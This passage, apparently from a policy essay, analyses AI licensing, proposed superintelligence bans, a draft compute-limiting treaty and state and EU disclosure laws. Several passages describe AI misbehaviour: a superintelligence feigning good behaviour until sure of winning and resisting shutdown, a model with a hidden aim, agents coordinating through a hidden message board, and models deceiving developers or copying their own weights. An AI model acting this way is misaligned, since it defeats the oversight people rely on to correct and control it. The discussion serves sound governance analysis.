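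Stricter supporters of licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for AGI, they would have the regulator refuse permission until somebody can. This position is coherent, but it turns licensing into a ban of unknown length, and lawmakers who want that should say so when they vote.

Testing before release would miss some problems. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Guha's co-authors, has said that such testing "is important, but it is not enough", Biometric Update reports. He also wants developers to report harmful incidents after release, so that the government can learn from them. A one-year licence would give the regulator a chance each year to act on those reports.

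### Who would control the regulator

Hawley objected to an agency because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". This can happen when a regulator relies on companies for information, or when its staff hope to work for them later. Marcus feared a milder version, in which the agency looked busy but changed nothing. The hearing gave some grounds for worry when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job.

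Blumenthal worried that regulators would lack expertise, and warned the witnesses that if Congress created agencies without enough money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around 'em". The framework he wrote with Hawley called for strong conflict-of-interest rules. S. 5616 would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and pay scales, and authorised $50 million for its work. The hiring powers and funding would help, but an office of that size would struggle to examine several developers whose own AI systems did the work of thousands of engineers.

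A licensing law may also achieve little even if it grants strong powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a set of criteria for assessing how well governments handle AI risks, includes records of actual intervention as well as rules on approval and suspension. That seems right, because a captured regulator could keep all its powers and never refuse a licence.

The president, rather than the companies, might capture the regulator. Under S. 5616, the president would have appointed the head of the office, with the Senate's consent, and appeals would have gone to a member of the president's cabinet. A president could pressure these officials to approve a friendly developer's model and reject a rival's. The president could even require military models to obey presidential orders without question as a condition of a licence. The independent body in the 2023 framework would be safer,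 provided the law protected its members from dismissal.

New hardware could make this power much stronger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would stop AI chips from doing a very large training run unless the developer had a digital licence. The licence would expire after a set time, so officials could revoke it by refusing to renew it. This would solve much of the enforcement problem, but whoever issued the licences could decide who was allowed to build AGI. The paper contrasts such licences with rules that apply equally to everyone, which are harder to use against a single company. If several independent authorities had to agree before a developer lost its licence, no single official could shut down a rival to a favoured company, but it would also take longer to stop a dangerous training run.

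American courts would limit some abuses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that licensing would be constitutional, partly because Congress can let agencies write flexible rules. That may be too confident, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency. A regulator might therefore lose in court unless Congress had described its powers precisely.

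### Whether licences would protect the leaders

A large company can afford lawyers and a safety department, but a small one may not. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could burden smaller developers, impede useful safety research and give a few rich companies even more of the market. Marcus told the Senate that such burdens were a way to "keep out the little players". Altman also recognised the danger, and said the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while leaving start-ups and open-source developers room to work.

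A high threshold would spare most small companies, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. For that company, the cost of a licence would be small compared with the cost of the enormous number of chips it already has to buy. Delay may matter more, because a leader waiting 90 days for permission can rely on income from its existing products, while a challenger may have nothing to sell until its first model is approved.

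Regulators might also come to prefer a small industry. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman said that having fewer developers at the frontier had benefits because the government could watch them more carefully, though he also wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. A few companies are easier to inspect than many, but an agency that thought this way might be slow to license new ones.

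Sceptics suspected that Altman wanted licensing to keep competitors out. By May 2025, however, he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. This reversal is some evidence that OpenAI did not expect to gain much from a licence, although asking for one had also become less useful under a new administration that disliked AI regulation. In September 2026 he promised to admit embedded evaluators, but they cannot stop a release, so this is weaker than the agency he proposed in 2023. Some politicians had moved in the opposite direction by then, and the Sanders-Casar bill would put advanced AI under a federal department with far more power than Altman had suggested.

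The entrepreneur and AI researcher Jeremy Howard raised a deeper objection in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. In his view, a regulator that demanded such a guarantee would leave the strongest models in the hands of a few companies and governments. Everyone else would have only limited products and be at the mercy of those with the full versions. Howard favoured openness, and wanted rules about harmful uses instead of limits on development.

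His alternative is hard to accept for models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but he identified a serious flaw in licences that cover only release. If the regulator refuses a licence because a model is too dangerous for the public, the developer's leaders are left with exclusive access to it, which makes it easier for them to seize power.

A licence meant to limit the first builder's power would have to cover the company's internal use of the model. It could require the company to give independent auditors and the regulator's experts the same version its executives use, and to record who gives the model instructions. If the regulator refused a release, the licence could restrict the company to using the model for approved safety work until it had fixed the problem. These conditions would be intrusive, and officials would need enough access to check them. Without these conditions,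 though, a strict regulator could make the developer's leaders more powerful every time it refused a release.

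## Banning or pausing the development of superintelligence

Some people want lawmakers to ban superintelligence openly instead of setting licence conditions that nobody can meet. Licensing assumes that a careful enough developer could build the system safely. Supporters of a ban think nobody can at present, so to them it doesn't matter how honest or public-spirited the first builder is.

### Why good intentions might not be enough

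Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that spent about two decades researching how to align superintelligence before it turned to campaigning against building one. They think that if a superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, whoever builds it.

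Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make models. Engineers adjust billions of parameters until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing down its goals. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and nobody can yet read the parameters well enough to know which goals the model has ended up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. It produced people who enjoy sweetness and who invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Somebody who knew only what evolution was selecting for would not have predicted that.

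A superintelligence whose goals were slightly wrong in this way would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. Since it would plan better than people do, it would behave well until it was sure of winning. Engineers could therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods would then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

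One objection is that developers have advantages evolution lacked, because they can examine a model's internals, test it and retrain it. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams asked to find a model's hidden aim succeeded, but the model was not cleverer than the people auditing it. Another objection is that each generation of AI could help to align the next, so that no single step is very large. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would first have to trust the AI that was helping, and that an AI able to solve alignment might already be dangerous.

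The book's near-certainty is its weakest point, because an argument with several plausible but disputed steps can't support such a confident conclusion. But a ban doesn't require certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. No regulator would approve an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, even though its passengers, unlike the people AI would endanger, could choose not to board.

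### The Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that letter, went further in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

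The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson among the signatories. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, but the heads of the leading developers did not.

The Statement's two conditions address different problems. Scientists might agree that a company could control superintelligence, and the public could still refuse to let that company have it. The Statement therefore responds both to people who fear accidents and to people who ask what right a developer has to such power. However, it doesn't specify who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus, or which public would have to agree, and an American majority could not consent on behalf of India or Nigeria.

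*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies in July 2026, made a milder request that concerned the speed of development rather than a ban. Someone can consistently support either the letter or a ban without supporting both. A person who thinks alignment is difficult but solvable might want a few more years to work on it, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a short delay would help much.

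### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Rep. Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold developers to their promises, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all said at some point that they would stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards.

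The bill is stricter than the Statement because its central ban, on superintelligence itself, would be permanent. The sponsors' summaries give no conditions for lifting it, so a developer that had solved alignment and won public support would still need Congress to change the law.

The separate ban on "precursor" traits may cover recursive self-improvement, which Casar said the bill targets (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria. If the bill is that broad, it might already apply to Claude, because METR thought AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

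The pause on other advanced AI would begin as soon as the bill became law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president would therefore have a lot of control over the pause's length. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, as presidents have sometimes left the Federal Election Commission without enough members to make decisions, or shorten it by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules.

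Developers could not deploy unreleased systems during the pause. Unless "deploy" included use inside the company, though, executives would have exclusive access to them.

After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems from development onwards. The bill would therefore give one cabinet secretary control over all three stages at which a government could require permission.

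The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. It could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide. These powers would help if officials found the system before it had run for long. But if the system could overthrow the government, an order to delete it might come too late, and officials would have to find every copy of its weights. The bill's protection therefore depends much more on stopping developers early.

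Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years, The Standard reports. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Executives are much more likely to take these penalties seriously than a fine of $1 million a day.

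Tom's Guide reports that a company could forfeit the intellectual property involved in a violation. The government normally keeps or sells what it confiscates, so unless the law required officials to destroy a forfeited model, the state could end up with the system it had forbidden the company to own.

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, even though it could end their employers' main business. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and even some people who share the sponsors' fears want something more limited. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure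 AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Banning self-improvement

Some politicians would prohibit recursive self-improvement, a step towards superintelligence in which AI builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring report that it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November 2026, has proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, with an independent agency to oversee AI safety.

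This route makes sense because, without recursive self-improvement, a three-month lead would probably stay at three months, giving rivals and governments time to respond to the leader. Developers could still sell better products, and their human researchers could keep improving them.

AI already leads part of the research at Anthropic, which makes it difficult to choose the share at which a law should apply. Waiting until AI led all of a company's research would be too late, but no lower threshold is obviously right, and the company would be measuring its own share.

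A ban's effect also depends on whether it covers the ability to self-improve or only the practice. Khanna's plan, as Crowell & Moring describe it, applies to models "capable of" self-improvement, which could outlaw a very good programming model even if customers used it only to build websites. A ban on the practice would leave such models on sale, but officials would need to see what thousands of agents were doing inside each developer. They could require the developer to keep records of the agents' work and have a person approve each change to how it trains its models. With enough agents, though, that person might approve changes without understanding them.

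Khanna's plan would also make it a crime for employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. This might be its best feature, because an engineer whose chief executive ordered him to remove a model's safeguards could refuse on the ground that he might go to prison. The provision would help less once AI systems did the engineering, since they can't be imprisoned.

### Stopping the buildings

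In March 2026, before he proposed banning superintelligence, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, which is far more than ordinary office computing needs.

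The moratorium would last until Congress had passed certain laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, share AI's economic gains with workers, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, let local communities reject data centres and ensure that building them created union jobs. The bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, but the moratorium could end without a ban on superintelligence or proof that anyone can control it.

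A data centre is much easier to inspect than an algorithm, and its long construction time makes it hard to build in secret. Restricting data centres is also popular. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to do so in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. But S. 4214 would not close existing data centres, and developers could keep training models in them. The companies that already had the most chips would keep their advantage, because nobody could build a rival site in the United States. The bill also would not affect an intelligence explosion that ran on existing hardware.

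The bill would also prohibit exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Read literally, this might stop Britain or Japan from buying those American chips until they passed laws on union jobs and electricity bills. That seems an odd condition to impose on countries whose help the United States would need to restrain China.

### What an international ban would need

A national ban leaves other countries free to continue developing superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, which is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. But separate laws would give countries no way to check each other's compliance.

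*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and other governance researchers at MIRI, sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A lower limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model. DeepSeek's V3 falls below the American and European thresholds but would have exceeded the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

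Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and in practice it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The draft needs such a low limit on chips because small clusters are easy to hide. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s drawing roughly 40 megawatts, and a foreign government could probably spot the site from satellite pictures or electricity records. A run of 10^24 would need only about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary warehouse could supply. Inspectors would therefore have to track the chips themselves from the factory onwards. This would be fairly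 easy for new chips, because so few companies can make them, but harder for the millions already in use, which inspectors would first have to find.

Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would repeat a few short segments of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer could not easily invent a false record, because the repeated segments would give different results. The method is less useful against AI agents that do AI research, which involves running finished models and may soon be more dangerous than training.

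Better algorithms would undermine all these limits. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, and a single H100 could train it in twelve hours. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A cap on computation would slow this research, since many improvements come from large experiments, but would probably not stop it.

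Finally, the coalition would need to deal with countries that refused to join or cheated. It could deny them chips and impose sanctions, then sabotage their data centres, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, but a treaty would improve on it by letting countries with nothing to hide show inspectors their data centres. Other governments would then less often have to guess what those countries were doing. Inspections would not make it safe to bomb a country with nuclear weapons, however, so compliance by China or Russia would depend mainly on whether they wanted the agreement to last.

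### Whether China would continue anyway

The most common objection to an American ban is that China would build superintelligence instead. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it.

A ban by the United States alone faces a strong objection. If Chinese developers are at most about a year behind, as Amodei thinks, a two-year pause could leave one of them in the lead, with the same unsolved alignment problem and a government that Americans cannot vote out. A unilateral pause might slow China somewhat, because its developers learn from American models, but the United States would lose much of its influence over how anyone builds AGI.

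The objection is weaker against a ban that covers both countries. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a Chinese superintelligence would kill the Chinese leadership too, so neither government could win the race. A government that thinks the danger is smaller might still prefer a verified stop to losing, and China has a particular reason to want one while it is behind. According to the findings of S. 4214, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did the same. If they mean it, they are waiting for an assurance that others will join them, which inspections could provide.

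Some countries would rather cheat, however. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. The treaty had no inspections. Sanders prefers to compare AI with Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 nuclear agreement, which did include inspections. Inspectors from each country spent years stationed outside a missile factory in the other, and both sides destroyed the missiles they had promised to. The agreement lasted until 2019. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a program, so an AI treaty would have to rely on counting chips.

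The United States and China have only begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that they had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported, and the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It is far from an agreement to limit training or admit inspectors, even though Khanna had asked the two presidents for "basic inspections and safety standards".

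The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the State Department to pursue a treaty, but the American pause would start without one. The bill's sponsors could answer much of the objection to pausing alone by making the longest and strictest parts of the pause depend on China accepting the same limits. This would give China a veto over American safety, as the sponsors might point out, but the United States could still ban the few systems it thought too dangerous for anyone to build.

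### Whether anyone could draw the line

Musk thinks superintelligence has arrived and LeCun thinks it is still far off, so a court could not rely on experts to decide whether a system qualified. Opponents of a ban conclude that the law would be either meaningless or so broad that it stopped ordinary AI.

A ban can set a limit well below the point at which a system becomes superintelligent, even if nobody knows exactly where that point is. A town does the same when it sets a speed limit near a school without knowing the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. The MIRI draft sets its limits on computation. They would prohibit many harmless models along with the dangerous ones, which is a real drawback, but an inspector could at least tell whether somebody had broken them.

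It is harder to decide how far below the danger to set the limit. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, so there is reason to leave a wide margin. But with a wide margin, companies lose more useful products and put more pressure on politicians to raise the limit. The objection therefore succeeds against a ban that relies only on a phrase like "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains", but a ban with limits that inspectors can measure would avoid most of it.

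### Who would control the enforcers

A ban meant to keep power from the first AGI builder would give a lot of power to whoever enforced it. A department that could inspect every data centre, close companies and imprison their staff could be very dangerous under a president who wanted to crush his opponents. If better algorithms made small computers dangerous, enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year. Governments might end up monitoring ordinary computers and deciding what mathematicians could publish.

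Restricting research has a precedent. American law has long treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and this has not destroyed free inquiry in physics. But far more people work on AI than ever worked on nuclear weapons, and AI methods have many harmless uses.

A supporter of the ban can reply that the power to stop people from building superintelligence is much smaller than the power to use it. Officials who can close a data centre still need soldiers, staff and taxpayers, as governments always have. A rule against all very large training runs also leaves them less room for favouritism than a licensing system does. This reply seems right about a simple ban, but it doesn't defend the Sanders-Casar bill, which would combine a ban with a licensing system under a single department.

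The most dangerous flaw in the bill would be an exemption for the government. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial*, the sponsors say that "no person or entity" could develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government, so the bill would need to make clear that "entity" does. Otherwise the army could legally build systems that everyone else had to destroy. An international agreement has the same problem on a larger scale, because its strongest members would be the hardest to punish. Letting each country's inspectors examine the other's military data centres would help, although both armies would strongly object.

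### What people would lose

A superintelligence that people could control might cure most diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying it could lead to a great many deaths. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would end all these deaths at once, but that building it now carried a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 13 years. On this crude calculation, removing the whole risk would justify a ban of up to 13 years, while removing one percentage point of it would justify a ban of up to about 16 months.

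The answer changes if future generations count. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, from a utilitarian point of view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live later. But the same reasoning counts against a truly permanent ban, since humanity would never get the benefits even if somebody learned how to build superintelligence safely. The Statement's conditional prohibition is better in this respect than the permanent one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

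A ban would also leave many benefits in place. Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind protein-structure system that earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, took only about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by outside estimates. Even the MIRI draft would allow a training run of that size without monitoring. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would slow useful work more than its ban on superintelligence would, because the pause would stop the training of large general-purpose models, which scientists use every day.

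### What the public thinks

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% figure may overstate support for a ban, since somebody who wants proof of safety might be satisfied with a strict licensing law. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, though that doesn't mean its figures are wrong.

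YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025. TIME reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and that 63% would prohibit systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. A larger share, 87%, wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

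In these polls, people gave their views on a hypothetical technology without being asked to give up anything in return. Support might fall if a ban meant higher prices, slower medical research or a Chinese lead. It might also have risen since, because both polls came before the break-in at Hugging Face. In one exit poll after the 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question covered everything from lost jobs to electricity bills, so many of those voters may never have thought about superintelligence.

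## Duties already in law: disclosure, incident reports, audits and fines

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned superintelligence or required a licence to build AGI. Their laws on frontier models mostly let developers build what they like, as long as they publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and tell the truth about both.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's main duties don't begin until 2028. The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

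### How California settled on disclosure

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and from using that model internally except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Unlike S. 5616, it would therefore have covered a company that kept a dangerous AGI for its own research.

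SB 1047 also required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After some amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

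Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the written safety policy, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Because SB 53 kept the threshold, it has the same gap that Newsom had criticised, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might need another law in future. Newsom seems to have accepted the threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter. That position is defensible, since a disclosure law isn't meant to keep dangerous models off the market.

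Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the act with California's approach. The text published by the New York State Senate repeats SB 53's statement that the legislature intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care,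 though neither law makes due care a legal duty.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, bringing back the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

In Utah, HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill later failed in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but it made supporting the bill politically risky for Republicans, who control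 Utah's legislature. HB 286 was not much stricter than SB 53, so the White House probably objected more to state regulation in general than to any particular duty.

### The main duties compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published from 2027 | Published from 2028 | Sent to the Commission, under a voluntary code |
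| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Only under general employment law | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Yes, under a general EU directive |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a model because it is dangerous | No | No | No | Yes, on the EU market |
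| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally chose which developers to cover by the cost of computation, but lawmakers agreed to switch to the revenue test (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*).

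### Publishing a safety framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. New York requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the list of topics.

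The law specifies which topics the framework must cover but largely lets the developer decide what to say about them. A developer could set its threshold for danger very high and still comply. It can also change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If an intelligence explosion had made research ten times faster, the public might not learn that the developer had dropped a promise until after what would normally be ten months of progress.

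When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These internal-use summaries are the most useful documents for detecting a secret AGI, but they are exempt from public records requests, so the public must rely on officials to understand them and act. The company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, though it must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

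The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a copy of their safety framework and, before they put a model on the market, a report on its risks. They also promise not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable by criteria they wrote themselves.

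OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it complies. European officials get more detail than Californian officials do. The public gets less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where that would help people assess or reduce the risks.

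### Reporting incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's rule. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The Illinois rule is better because a company can't delay its report by taking weeks to confirm what it already suspects.

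The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
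- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not trigger the first of these if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have triggered any of them, although the law was in force at the time and most people would expect it to cover such an event. The break-in injured nobody and is not known to have done anything like $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' use of a hidden message board counted as deceiving the company, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that either way.

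New York's original bill would probably have covered it. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the incidents in that version included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the amended act uses California's wording instead. Legislators who wanted to make SB 53 more useful could start by adopting New York's original definition.

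Under the EU's code, a signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline explicitly covers a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is hurt.

### Protecting whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but an officer accused in a report does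 not see it.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without these duties who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. This limitation is serious because much of what is dangerous about AI may still be legal.

SB 53 also limits its protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law may not protect Balesni and Korbak even if OpenAI did dismiss them over their contact with evaluators. Adding independent evaluators to the list would be a small change and would make audits much more useful.

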